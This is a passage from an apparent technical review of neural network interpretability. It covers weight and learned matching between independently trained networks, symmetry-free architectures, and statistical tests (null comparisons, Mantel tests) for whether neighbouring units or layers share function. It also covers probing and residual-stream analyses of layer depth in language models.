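Matching methods for transformers therefore also estimate a rotation. Theus and colleagues solve directly for the rotation that best aligns all the weights attached to the residual stream. They pair attention heads by comparing the two matrix products that determine where a head attends and what it copies, and they pair feed-forward units as in Git Re-Basin. A version they call learned matching starts from this result and refines it in steps. Each step blends the networks in random, roughly equal proportions, measures the blend's loss on training data, and adjusts the reorderings and the rotation to reduce that loss.

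They tried this on small vision transformers (which treat patches of an image as tokens) and on small language models in the style of GPT-2. Learned matching that could only reorder the residual stream lowered the barrier between vision transformers on CIFAR-10 from 1.69 to 0.45, and allowing rotations lowered it to zero. For the language models, the barrier fell from 4.35 to 1.58 with reordering alone and to 0.41 with rotations. Learning barely changed the pairings of units and heads that weight matching had set, so nearly all of its improvement came from refining the rotation.

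In June 2026 Li and Shen extended the approach to published models with up to about 6.9 billion parameters. Their method, dual learned matching, transforms both networks instead of one, and also fits the invertible maps inside attention heads. It doesn't learn the pairings of units and heads. When Li and Shen let it learn them, no pairing changed. The two language models in each Pythia pair had the same architecture, but one was trained on a text collection called the Pile and the other on a version without duplicates. The table gives loss barriers from both studies.

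| Pair of networks | No matching | Weight matching | Learned matching | Dual learned matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 1.69 | 0.36 | 0.00 | – |
| Small GPT-2-style model | 4.35 | 1.57 | 0.41 | – |
| ViT-L vision transformer, ImageNet | 6.47 | 6.48 | 1.23 | 0.66 |
| Pythia, 160 million parameters | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.42 | 0.23 |

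For a language model, a barrier of 0.18 means that the worst blend's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) is about 1.2 times that of the originals. The 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia pair also reached 0.18. A pair of 7-billion-parameter OLMo models stayed at 1.53, which means a perplexity about 4.6 times that of the originals. The two ViT-L models classify 85.8 and 83.0 percent of ImageNet pictures correctly. Accuracy along the path between them stayed at or above 69.4 percent with matching, but dropped below 0.1 percent without it.

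Weight matching alone barely helped these larger models, even though it included a rotation. Most of the improvement came from the continuous maps, which were fitted to the loss. In the 160-million-parameter Pythia pair, leaving out the maps for values and outputs raised the barrier from 0.18 to 0.37, but leaving out those for queries and keys did not change it. This may be because Pythia uses rotary position encoding, which, as Tran and colleagues proved, leaves the query-key maps little freedom.

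Li and Shen also proved that any blend produced by transforming both networks can be produced by transforming only one. The advantage of transforming both must therefore come from an easier search. This means that a barrier that remains after matching may be partly due to a poor search.

The low barriers should be interpreted cautiously. The procedure fitted the language models' maps on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and the barriers were measured on held-out text from the same collection. A nine-to-one blend of the largest Pythia pair had a perplexity of about 9.7, clearly better than the originals' roughly 13. Function-preserving maps can't change the originals' outputs, so the fitting probably adapted the blends to WikiText as well as aligning the networks. On other tasks, the blends lacked much of the originals' ability. The original 1-billion-parameter Pythia answered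 83.9 percent of a set of science questions correctly, compared with 64.4 percent for the matched blend and 35.5 percent for the unmatched one.

A low barrier after learned matching is weaker evidence that individual units correspond than a low barrier after reordering alone. The fitting adjusts thousands or millions of continuous numbers to make the blend work, so it can compensate for imperfect pairs. Repeating the fitting from a random pairing of the feed-forward units would test how much the pairing itself contributes. If the barrier were equally low, the original pairing would not have mattered.

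### Low barriers without matched units

Blending two networks can succeed without fitted maps, even when their units don't match. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) averaged independently trained image classifiers without reordering their units. When the networks were wide enough, the average was nearly as accurate as the originals. For ResNet-20s with 32 times the usual width, averaging lost 2.7 percentage points of accuracy, compared with 5.1 after weight matching. Shuffling one network's units before averaging made little difference. To bring the loss barrier near zero as well, they had to rescale the output scores, which doesn't change the predicted labels.

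To see how this works, look at what the second layer of an averaged network computes. Its weights are $(W_A + W_B)/2$, and suppose that the activity it receives is $(a_A + a_B)/2$. Their product is

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\big(W_A a_A + W_B a_B + W_A a_B + W_B a_A\big)$$

The last two terms are interference, in which one network's weights are applied to the other's activity. Trained networks often use only a few of the directions available in a wide layer, and two such networks are unlikely to use the same ones, so the interference is small. The blended network then runs both computations side by side, as an ensemble of the two would. The signal shrinks with every layer, which is why the outputs need rescaling. Ito and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they changed the training so that the weights spread over more directions.

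*Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai, November 2026) searches for the order of B's units that minimises interference. The search does not reward similarity between units. For VGG-11, a convolutional network, at its ordinary width on CIFAR-10, the original networks averaged 86.7 percent accuracy. Averaging their weights directly gave 60.9 percent, averaging after weight matching gave 80.4 percent, and averaging after minimising interference gave 87.1 percent.

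The same method merged a network trained on handwritten digits with one trained on pictures of clothing, this time by adding their weights. The merged network's outputs closely followed the average of the two original networks' outputs. The original networks had learned different tasks, so there is little reason to think each unit in one had a counterpart in the other.

A low barrier can therefore arise either because units match or because they don't interfere with each other, and the barrier alone doesn't show which. Matching remains the more natural explanation where weight matching succeeds in narrow networks and the stored order does badly. In the same experiments, plain digit classifiers with 512 units per layer kept their full 97.6 percent accuracy after weight matching, compared with 93.4 percent without it. A claim that particular units recur needs evidence that the matched pairs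 are similar, not just a low barrier.

### Networks without the symmetry

If independently trained networks differ only by the order of their units, then networks whose units can't be reordered should need no matching. Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024) built two kinds of such networks in *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*. The first keeps some of each unit's incoming weights fixed during training, with a different set fixed for each unit. The second replaces the elementwise nonlinearity with $\sigma(x) = \eta(Fx) \odot x$, where $\eta$ maps each number into the range from 0 to 1 and $F$ is a fixed random matrix. The factor that multiplies unit 7's input then depends on a particular mixture of all the units, so unit 7 can't be swapped with unit 8 without changing what the network computes.

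The table shows how much the loss rose at the midpoint between two trained networks. The networks were aligned only for the weight matching column. Both networks in a pair had the same fixed numbers but were otherwise trained independently.

| Network | Standard | Standard, weight-matched | Fixed nonlinearity matrix | Fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, MNIST | 0.188 | −0.006 | 0.117 | −0.012 |
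| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3.287 | 2.041 | 2.521 | 0.934 |
| ResNet, 8 times as wide | 2.640 | 0.509 | 1.492 | 0.031 |
| Graph neural network | 1.475 | 0.269 | 0.901 | 0.095 |

The fixed-weight networks blended better than matched standard ones, perhaps because weight matching doesn't always find the best order for the neurons. But the fixed weights had to be large. Lim and colleagues typically drew them with a standard deviation of 1, about thirty times that of the trained weights.

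Bürgin and colleagues showed in 2026 why the size of the fixed weights matters. They set these weights to zero, so each unit lacked certain connections. The pattern of connections still differed between units, which in theory rules out reordering them. In practice, training did not settle which unit learned which feature. The barrier between two trained networks was high in the stored order, as in standard networks, and activation matching reduced it about as well.

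Their explanation is based on the size of the weights that a unit needs to compute a given feature. Suppose the input is $(s, \varepsilon s, t, \varepsilon t)$ for two quantities $s$ and $t$. Unit 1 receives only the first and fourth numbers, and unit 2 only the second and third. If $\varepsilon = 1$, both units receive $s$ and $t$ at full scale, so either can learn either feature despite their different connections, and the random initialization determines which does. If $\varepsilon = 0.01$, unit 1 needs a weight of 100 to recover $t$, while unit 2 needs a weight of 1. Training tends to favour small weights, so unit 2 will usually be the one that learns to respond to $t$.

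Large fixed weights create such differences more reliably, because each unit starts with a strong bias towards certain features. How well this works also depends on the data. With 64 units per layer and large fixed weights, blending two networks lowered training accuracy by 46.4 percentage points when the data varied in only 2 directions, but by 6.1 points when they varied in 32. In 2 directions, the 64 fixed biases are crowded together and many units remain nearly interchangeable. A strong built-in bias also leaves a unit less freedom to learn other features.

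### Partners and neighbours

Matching neurons between networks does not show that units form neighbourhoods. The matching score is a sum of one term per pair, and it does not depend on which units are stored next to each other. Shuffling the units within each network before finding the best matching therefore leaves the partners and the score unchanged.

We can still check whether neighbouring units have neighbouring partners. In the small example, the adjacent units A1 and A2 have adjacent partners, B2 and B3, but the partners of A2 and A3 are B3 and B1, which are not adjacent. If every order is equally likely, about 2 of the 511 adjacent pairs in a layer of 512 units should have adjacent partners by chance. A much higher count usually means that the two networks share a history, such as fine-tuning from the same model, or that someone sorted their units. It is best to shuffle one network's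 units before matching, because a search that starts from the stored order may favour that order.

Even if most adjacent pairs of units stayed adjacent after matching, that would not show that neighbourhood is meaningful. In networks with large fixed weights, almost all adjacent pairs would stay adjacent because those weights make each unit identifiable, but they don't make its neighbours meaningful. Showing that neighbourhood is meaningful requires comparing units within a network and finding that functional similarity falls as distance grows.

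Matching can help with that comparison if the distance does not change when the units are reordered. If certain units in A are strongly linked in the weight graph, their partners in B can be checked for the same links. The dot products within A are 0 for A1 and A2, 1 for A1 and A3, and −1 for A2 and A3. For their partners in B they are 0.20, 0.88 and −0.90, so the pattern recurs. The agreement is automatic here because the matching already chose partners with nearly identical weights. A real test should match units on one kind of evidence and compare their relations on another, for instance by matching on activity and then comparing the weights between units.

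## Setting up a test of whether neighbours do related things

To test whether neighbouring parts of a network do related things, one compares how far apart components are with how alike they are in function. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the components, such as units, attention heads, groups of units or whole layers.
2. Choose a distance between them.
3. Choose a measure of functional similarity that makes no use of that distance.
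4. Choose a null comparison, which gives the result to expect if distance and function were unrelated.
5. Check whether distance predicts similarity better than it does in the null comparison.

It is best to fix the first four choices before looking at any results, because some of the many possible combinations will look positive by chance.

### Which distances qualify

A distance that changes under a function-preserving reordering cannot measure function. Suppose a reordering moves unit $i$ to position $\pi(i)$. If $d$ is the distance in the original network and $d'$ the same distance computed from the reordered weights, the rule is

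$$d'(\pi(i), \pi(j)) = d(i, j) \quad \text{for every pair of units.}$$

Index distance fails, while depth distance, membership of the same head, weight-graph distance and activation-space distance all pass.

Passing is only a minimum requirement. Rescaling a ReLU unit also preserves the network's function, but it strengthens some of the unit's links in the weight graph and weakens others. A test based on weights should therefore normalise them first, or check that the result survives rescaling. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) normalises for one source of arbitrary scale. When a network standardises and rescales each channel after a convolution, the paper includes that scaling in the strength of the link.

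### An example with six units

A layer has six units, three that respond to edges (E) and three that respond to colours (C). The correlation is 0.8 between two units of the same type and 0.1 between two units of different types. The table shows the mean correlation between units stored next to each other.

| Stored order | Adjacent pairs from one family | Mean correlation of adjacent units |
|---|---|---|
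| E C E C E C | 0 of 5 | 0.10 |
| E E E C C C | 4 of 5 | 0.66 |
| Average over all orders | 2 of 5 | 0.38 |

The network computes the same function whatever order its units are in. Someone might conclude from the second file that neighbours are alike, and from the first that they are different. The 0.38 is just the average over all 15 pairs of units, six of which come from one family.

A random order scores 0.66, as the tidy second order does, one time in ten, because two of the 20 ways to arrange three E's and three C's keep the families together. With only six units, even a perfect result cannot pass the usual 5 percent threshold.

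Suppose the edge units draw on one set of inputs and the colour units on another, and two units count as close if they draw on the same set. Close pairs then have a mean correlation of 0.8, whatever order the units are stored in. The null comparison shuffles which unit goes with which set of inputs, and gives 0.38 on average. One shuffle in ten still gives 0.8, but with two families of ten units each, only one in 92,378 would.

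### Measures of functional similarity

**Activation correlation** compares how two units respond to the same inputs. It doesn't measure whether later layers use those responses, and the result depends on which inputs are sampled. A unit that detects cows and a unit that detects grass will look alike if every cow in the sample stands on grass. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, correlate ranks instead of raw values, because two units can rise and fall together without being linearly related. They also square the result, so units that respond in opposite ways count as similar.

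**Centred kernel alignment** (CKA) compares groups of units, such as two heads or two layers. Let $X$ and $Y$ be tables of the groups' activity, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, and subtract each column's mean. With $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ for the sum of a table's squared entries, the linear version is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

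CKA runs from 0 to 1, and for two single units it equals their squared correlation. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for neural networks because reordering, rotating or uniformly rescaling either group leaves it unchanged. It therefore does not depend on which unit carries which information. CKA also gives the most weight to the directions in which activity varies most, so it can miss a faint signal that strongly affects the output.

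**Shared nearest neighbours**, also called mutual k-NN, is another measure for comparing groups, in which the "neighbours" are inputs, not units. For each input, it finds the $k$ other inputs that produce the most similar activity in the first group, does the same for the second group, and records the share of inputs that appear in both lists. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (Wolfram and Schein, 2025) gives an example with 2,048 web texts and $k = 10$. For one text about ice climbing, a layer of Llama 3.1 and a layer of Gemma 2 had seven of their ten nearest texts in common. The measure does not capture how far apart the inputs are or what makes them close. In this example, many of the shared texts ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter.

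A component's **ablation profile** lists how much performance drops on each of several tasks when that component is switched off. Two components are similar if their profiles are. This measure misses any role that other components can take over. The result can also depend on what replaces the missing activity, usually zero or the component's average. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) removed sets of neurons from language models and found that this choice made little difference to the ranking, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.98 between the accuracy lost with each replacement.

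Removing a single neuron from a language model often has too small an effect for this measure. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) tested a model with 250,880 feed-forward neurons. Removing one neuron typically changed the model's loss on reasoning text by 0.000024, about a quarter of the change from rounding-sized noise. Adding up the effects of single neurons also did not predict the effect of removing a group, because the effects partly cancelled. Profiles are therefore more useful for attention heads or groups of neurons.

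**Double dissociation** is a stricter use of ablation. Suppose a network scores 90 percent on both arithmetic and grammar. Removing group A lowers arithmetic to 55 percent and grammar to 88, while removing group B lowers arithmetic to 89 and grammar to 60. The first result alone could mean that any damage hurts arithmetic more, but the second rules that out. A double dissociation applies only to the groups and tasks compared, and does not show how each group works. To test neighbourhood, one groups neurons by distance and checks whether these groups dissociate more often than random groups do.

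### Why selectivity and causal need can disagree

A unit is selective for a task if it responds more, or varies more, during that task than during others. Selectivity is easy to measure, and researchers often take it as a sign that the network needs the unit for the task. In a comparison of methods from neuroscience and AI, He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) warn that selectivity shows only a correlation between the unit's activity and the task.

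Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, measured both in small recurrent networks (networks that process a sequence step by step) trained on 11 cognitive tasks. They looked at two tasks with little in common: responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus, and judging which of two stimuli is stronger. In networks with the tanh nonlinearity, 30 percent of the units were specialised for one of the tasks, judging by their activity. Yet removing the units assigned to each task gave a double dissociation score of 0.00, because the damage to the other task was as large as the intended damage. In networks with softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, 74 percent of the units were specialised and the score was 0.59. (The tanh networks did show a dissociation when Saha and colleagues removed directions of activity instead of units.)

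Another reason for disagreement is that neurons can have backups, which carry much the same information. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) selected neurons in the language model BERT whose activity helps a simple classifier tell AI-written text from human text. Neutralising them lowered the classifier's accuracy on GPT-4's text by 0.03 percentage points, against 0.01 for random neurons, because the classifier read all 9,216 neurons and thousands of others carried similar information. The loss was clearly larger for only one of six text generators, at about 1 point. This experiment measures the effect on the classifier rather than on BERT itself, but *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) found the same pattern in a language model's own predictions. Removing single units with a readable grammatical role hardly changed the predictions,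 because many units carried each feature.

The claim that neighbours respond to similar things is separate from the claim that they are needed for similar things. Correlated responses support only the first. A negative ablation result may mean that the network has spare copies of the removed units, so one should remove larger groups before concluding that the units are unrelated.

### Null comparisons

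Each null comparison preserves some properties of the network and scrambles the rest. The preserved properties alone can't explain a result that exceeds the null comparison.

| Null comparison | What it keeps | What it scrambles |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffling units within a layer | The units, their functions and the number in each layer | Which unit has which place |
| Random groups of equal size | Group sizes and, if matched, layers | Which units belong together |
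| Shuffled weights | The sizes of the weights in each layer | Which units they connect |
| An untrained network | The architecture and the initialisation | Everything learned in training |

Shuffling units within a layer works as a null for any measure of distance between units in that layer, but not for distance in depth, because it never moves a unit to another layer.

Random groups matter most in ablation tests, because removing enough units damages any network. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) identified the units in language models that responded most to grammatical agreement. Removing the top 0.5 percent had an average effect of 5.34 percent on a grammar benchmark, compared with 0.97 percent for the same number of random units. Removing 5 percent had an average effect of 15.17 percent for the selected units and 12.72 percent for random ones. Without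 the random groups, the larger ablation would seem to be stronger evidence that the selected units matter for grammar.

To make the comparison fair, each random group should also take the same number of neurons from each layer as the group being tested. For example, *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) links the plural ending "-s" to a group of nine neurons spread over seven layers.

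Shuffling a network's weights tests whether a pattern depends on the learned connections or only on the mix of large and small weights. Filan and colleagues shuffled each layer's weights 50 times and used a score called the normalised cut to compare how cleanly the real and shuffled networks split into clusters. Shuffled networks no longer perform the task, so they are a useful baseline for measuring structure but not damage from ablation.

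An untrained network shows what the architecture produces by itself. In a transformer, for example, the shared residual stream makes successive layers similar even before training. The last two nulls can lead to different conclusions. Filan and colleagues trained mid-sized image classifiers and removed most of their weights. In all but one training condition, the pruned networks were more clusterable than untrained ones, but they were typically more clusterable than shuffled versions of themselves only if training had included dropout (randomly silencing units). In digit classifiers trained without dropout, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) found that the connections left after pruning were, on average, less clusterable than random ones.

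Similarity scores have their own chance levels. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that CKA between unrelated groups rises with the number of units relative to the number of inputs. For two groups of $d$ units containing pure noise, CKA on $n$ inputs is about $d/(n+d)$, so two unrelated layers of 1,024 units score about 0.5 on 1,024 inputs. Raw CKA can therefore make large groups look more alike than small ones. The chance level of shared nearest neighbours is $k/(n-1)$ at any width, or about 0.01 with $k = 10$ on the same number of inputs. Gröger and colleagues find the chance level for any measure by shuffling which input goes with which row in one of the two tables.

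### Why pairwise distances need a matrix permutation test

A layer of 512 units has 130,816 pairs, but the pairs are not independent. Each unit belongs to 511 of them, so one unusual unit affects all 511. An ordinary significance test treats the pairs as independent and gives p-values that are far too small.

The Mantel test, which Nathan Mantel devised in 1967 to look for clusters of cancer cases, avoids this by shuffling units instead of pairs. Put the distances in a table $D$ and the functional similarities in a table $S$, both with one row and one column per unit. Then:

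1. Compute the correlation between the entries of $D$ and $S$ over all pairs, and call its strength in the predicted direction $T$.
2. Draw a random order of the units and rearrange the rows and columns of $D$ in that order, leaving $S$ alone.
3. Compute the correlation again, and repeat $K$ times to get $T_1, \dots, T_K$.
4. Compute the p-value

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of } T_k \ge T}{K + 1}$$

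Shuffling the rows and columns together preserves each unit's set of distances to the other units, so a unit with unusual distances still has them in every shuffle. With $K = 999$ shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001.

Wolfram and Schein show how much the dependence can matter. They used tables comparing the layers of two models to test whether layers at matching depths were more similar than other pairs. A test that treated the table's cells as independent gave a p-value of at most 0.0000008 for any pair of models. Resampling the table in five-by-five blocks, which keeps nearby cells together, raised the maximum about 6,000-fold, to 0.005. The conclusion held, but the first test had overstated the evidence for it.

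The Mantel test fails if distance and function both vary smoothly with some third quantity. In *Dismantling the Mantel tests*, Guillot and Rousset (2011) simulated pairs of unrelated variables, such as a gene's frequency and the temperature, that each changed gradually across a map. When this pattern was strong, a test meant to give 5 percent false positives gave 25 to 40 percent, because the shuffling destroyed the gradual change as well as any link between the variables. The usual correction, which adds a third table of map distances, did not solve the problem.

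If weights and functions both change gradually with depth, they will be correlated across the network even if they are unrelated within every layer. The test can avoid this by shuffling units only within their own layers. The problem doesn't arise for index distance within one standard layer, because training makes every order of the units equally likely.

### Common errors and how they show

A common error is to compare groups from single layers with random groups from the whole network. Suppose two layers have six units each, with a correlation of 0.5 between any two units in the same layer and 0.1 between units in different layers. Each unit is equally correlated with every other unit in its layer, yet any group from one layer averages 0.5, while random pairs from the whole network average 0.28. The apparent effect disappears when the random groups come from the same layer. Hod and colleagues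 avoid the error by splitting each cluster by layer and comparing each part with 19 random groups of the same size from that layer.

Choosing the number of clusters after seeing the results makes a false positive more likely. With ten independent tests at the 5 percent level, the probability of at least one false positive is 40 percent. Different numbers of clusters give related results, so the true figure would be lower. An effect that appears with 12 clusters but not with 10 or 14 is a sign of this error. Filan and colleagues fixed the number at 12, then checked 2, 4, 7 and 10 and found similar results except with 2 clusters. If a search is unavoidable, Gröger and colleagues' advice for picking the best-matching layers also applies, which is to run the same search on every shuffled version and compare the best real result with the best shuffled ones.

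A single training run can't show that a kind of network has meaningful neighbourhoods, however many units it contains, because a new random start may give a different answer. Shuffling the units tests whether the pattern in that network is due to chance, not whether training would produce it again. Hod and colleagues trained five networks for each of their smaller designs and combined the results. Even with several runs, discarding some can make the results unrepresentative. Some of Filan and colleagues' networks split almost perfectly into clusters because a few neurons had become nearly disconnected from the rest, and the team retrained them until this no longer happened. This was sensible, but the remaining runs are no longer an unfiltered sample of what training produces.

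The last error is to define distance and function from the same data. Among 512 unrelated units recorded on 100 inputs, the most correlated pair will have a correlation of about 0.4 by chance. If one calls such pairs close and then measures their similarity on the same inputs, they will look related, but on new inputs their similarity will be about zero. Hod and colleagues therefore cluster units by their activity on one set of images and measure ablation damage on another.

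Testing on new inputs isn't enough if distance and function are the same quantity. Units grouped by correlation will often stay correlated on new images, which shows that the correlation is stable but not that closeness predicts anything else. A distance between layers based on the damage from swapping them has the same problem, because that damage already measures function. A more informative test measures distance from the weights and function by ablation, so that neighbours could turn out to do unrelated things.

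## Layer depth: what each level of the network represents

Reordering the neurons within each layer doesn't change how many layers apart two neurons are, but that alone doesn't show that this distance predicts function. To test this, researchers have mostly looked at what information they can decode from the activity at each layer.

### The BERT pipeline and its critics

Older language software was a chain of separate programs. One labelled each word's part of speech, the next worked out the grammar of the sentence, and later ones identified names, who did what to whom (semantic roles) and which expressions refer to the same thing (coreference). Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) claimed in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* that BERT's layers represent these steps in roughly the same order.

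They kept BERT's weights fixed and trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict the labels from its activity. A probe received only the vectors of the words in question, so any information about the rest of the sentence had to come from BERT. The team then scored depth in two ways. In the first, the probe received a weighted average of all layers and learned the weights along with the task. If $s_\ell$ is the weight on layer $\ell$, the task's centre of gravity is $\sum_\ell \ell\, s_\ell$. In the second, they trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last. If $\Delta_\ell$ is the improvement from adding layer $\ell$, the expected layer is

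$$\frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell\,\Delta_\ell}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta_\ell}$$

Suppose a probe scores 70 on the word vectors alone and then 80, 86, 89 and 90 as four layers are added. The improvements are 10, 6, 3 and 1, and the expected layer is (10 + 12 + 9 + 4) / 20 = 1.75.

In the 24-layer version of BERT, parts of speech came first on average, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. These averages don't show how widely a task is spread across layers. For two of the semantic tasks the weights were close to uniform, and uniform weights over layers 0 to 24 have a centre of gravity of 12, the same as a task that depends on layer 12 alone. The two scores also differed for many tasks, with the largest improvements in layers 1 to 7 and the learned weights concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Individual sentences could also depart from the average order. In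 a sentence about a player who "smoked Toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled Toronto as a place and changed this to an organisation only after they had identified its semantic role.

De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, found a similar order in a Dutch BERT and a multilingual one, but the order was less clear within a single task. For part-of-speech labelling, the best layers were 5 to 9. Probes on all layers of both models labelled 85 percent of the test words correctly, so de Vries and colleagues examined the rest. Accuracy on closed classes such as pronouns levelled off at about the sixth layer, while adjectives and adverbs became harder to identify in later layers. In one sentence, probes mislabelled the Dutch word for "but" from layers 4, 5 and 10 of the Dutch model and labelled it correctly from all the others.

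Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021) made a more damaging reply in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*. They pointed out that the tasks differ in how much text a decision spans. A name may be three words long, while two grammatically linked words may be ten words apart, and for several tasks longer spans needed more layers. When they compared spans of similar length, grammatical dependencies had a lower expected layer than names in every length range. When the test data combined short names with long dependencies, names had the lower expected layer. By varying the mix of lengths, they could obtain 196 different orders for seven tasks. Jingcheng Niu and colleagues re-examined the original evidence in 2022 and concluded that it did not establish a pipeline.

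### Readable is not the same as computed

More recently, Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 language models, including newer ones, for two properties of a word: its base form ("walk" for "walked") and its inflection (past tense, plural and so on). To control for memorisation, they also gave each word form a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. A probe can learn random labels only by memorising them, so selectivity, the difference between accuracy on real and random labels, shows how much of the probe's accuracy comes from general structure.

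In English, a linear probe identified the base form with 80 to 100 percent accuracy in early layers and did worse in later ones. But selectivity was near zero, so the probe could have memorised much of what it got right in those early layers. Accuracy for inflection stayed close to 90 percent or higher across the layers, with selectivity of 0.4 to 0.6, so these models do not represent tense in just one layer.

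Information that layer 2 adds to the residual stream may still be readable at layer 20. A successful probe at layer 20 shows that the information is present there, but not that layer 20 computed it or that anything later uses it.

### Why neighbouring layers look alike anyway

The same accumulation creates a trap for anyone who compares layers directly. A common measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Suppose the stream starts as a vector of length 1, and each layer adds an update of length $r$ that is perpendicular to everything before it. The streams after $m$ and $n$ layers, with $m < n$, then have a cosine similarity of

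$$\cos(h_m, h_n) = \sqrt{\frac{1 + m r^2}{1 + n r^2}}$$

With $r = 0.1$, the stream's similarity to its starting point is 0.995 after one layer, 0.953 after ten and 0.877 after thirty. The calculation does not depend on what the layers do, so one could resolve pronouns and the next could do arithmetic, and their outputs would still look almost identical. Similarity also falls smoothly with depth distance, as it would if neighbouring layers did related work. A Mantel test that shuffles the layers would probably give a very small p-value, because shuffling destroys the order in which updates accumulate in the stream.

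Late layers look especially alike. If the starting vector is negligible and all updates have the same length, the similarity between layers $\ell$ and $\ell+1$ is $\sqrt{\ell/(\ell+1)}$, which exceeds 0.95 from layer 10 onwards. Judged by similarity, layer 27 would seem to do almost nothing, although its update is as large as layer 1's. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) divides a model's middle layers into active reasoning layers and redundant "idle" ones. High similarity between successive states would not by itself justify calling a layer idle. *Write Back the Δ* (2026) reports that adjacent states in real models are highly similar even though the changes add up over many layers.

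One remedy is to compare the measured similarity between layers with the similarity that unrelated updates would produce. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) derives such a reference for CKA, using updates that are uncorrelated across layers but equally variable. If real layers are no more alike than this reference, their similarity is not evidence that they have related functions.

The other remedy is to compare what the layers add. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) measures each update's size relative to the stream and its angle to the stream. In the middle layers, the updates are nearly perpendicular to the stream, so the simple model above is a fair approximation there. Later updates tend to be smaller and point more in the stream's direction.

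Comparisons of updates also need a baseline. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) compares the updates of adjacent layers in a Llama model whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions. Cosine similarities between random directions in that many dimensions would have a standard deviation of about 0.016. For adjacent layers' updates on unrelated tokens, the measured standard deviation was 0.033, because each layer's updates mostly occupy only 500 to 800 dimensions. Against that baseline, a similarity below −0.1 on the same token is about three standard deviations from the mean, and most cases that met this cut-off were between −0.15 and −0.25. The updates of adjacent layers therefore sometimes partly cancel, which a comparison of the streams would not show.

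### Agreement between separately trained models

Two separately trained models share no residual stream, so nothing carries over from one model's layers to the other's. If their layers still match by depth, this is probably because of something both models learned. Similarity between layers of different models is therefore better evidence of what the layers learned than similarity between layers of the same model.

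Wolfram and Schein looked for such agreement in 24 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. At every layer, they used the activity on the last token to find each text's nearest neighbours among 2,048 web texts, then compared these neighbours between layers. For the text about ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of their ten nearest neighbours. Layer 30 of Llama and layer 40 of Gemma shared six, but layers 10 and 30 of Llama shared none. Unrelated layers would share about 0.05 neighbours per text, so the two Llama layers were no more alike on this text than expected by chance.

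For all 276 pairs of models, layers at corresponding depths were more similar on average than other layers. Middle layers agreed across models about as well as early and late ones. When Wolfram and Schein compared an 80-layer Llama with a 32-layer Mistral, the early layers matched almost one to one, while many middle layers of the larger model corresponded to a few in the smaller one.

"Corresponding depth" is only approximate here, though. Layer 10 is 31 percent of the way through Llama's 32 layers, and layer 20 is 48 percent of the way through Gemma's 42. The statistical test allowed for this by counting a band of layers as corresponding. Layer 10 of Llama could match any of Gemma's layers from 10 to 20, and for the 80-layer and 32-layer models, the band was 49 layers wide. The result establishes that the representations occur in a common order, but not the precise depth of each one.

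Some of the models are also related, such as the base and instruction-tuned versions of the same Llama model. That can't explain the agreement between models from different companies, although similar training data might.

In an experiment with random strings of characters, early and late layers of different models agreed on the strings' neighbours, often grouping strings that ended in the same characters, but the middle layers did not agree, and the depth pattern disappeared. This counts against the idea that two models match in the middle merely because they match at both ends and change gradually in between. Middle layers are therefore not simply a blend of the two ends, and the correspondence between models depends on the input. The correspondence was present but weak when one model received English texts and the other received their German translations.

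The nearest-neighbour comparison shows only that layers match by depth across models. It doesn't identify what each layer represents, and Wolfram and Schein found no obvious feature shared by neighbouring texts in the later layers of Llama and Gemma. The match by depth might lead one to expect that a simple linear map could carry activity from a shallow model into a deeper one, but testing this would require interventions.

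### Guess, then refine

Another way to describe a layer is by the next word that could be predicted from it. The last step of a language model converts the residual stream into a score for every token in its vocabulary. A tuned lens applies that step to an earlier layer, after a learned linear correction for differences between layers. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, used it on four models released between 2019 and 2024 and described the models' predictions as "guess, then refine".

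At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75 percent of the top predictions were among the ten most frequent tokens, compared with about a third of the final predictions. Roughly 80 percent of those early predictions changed by the last layer, while early predictions of rarer tokens almost always changed.

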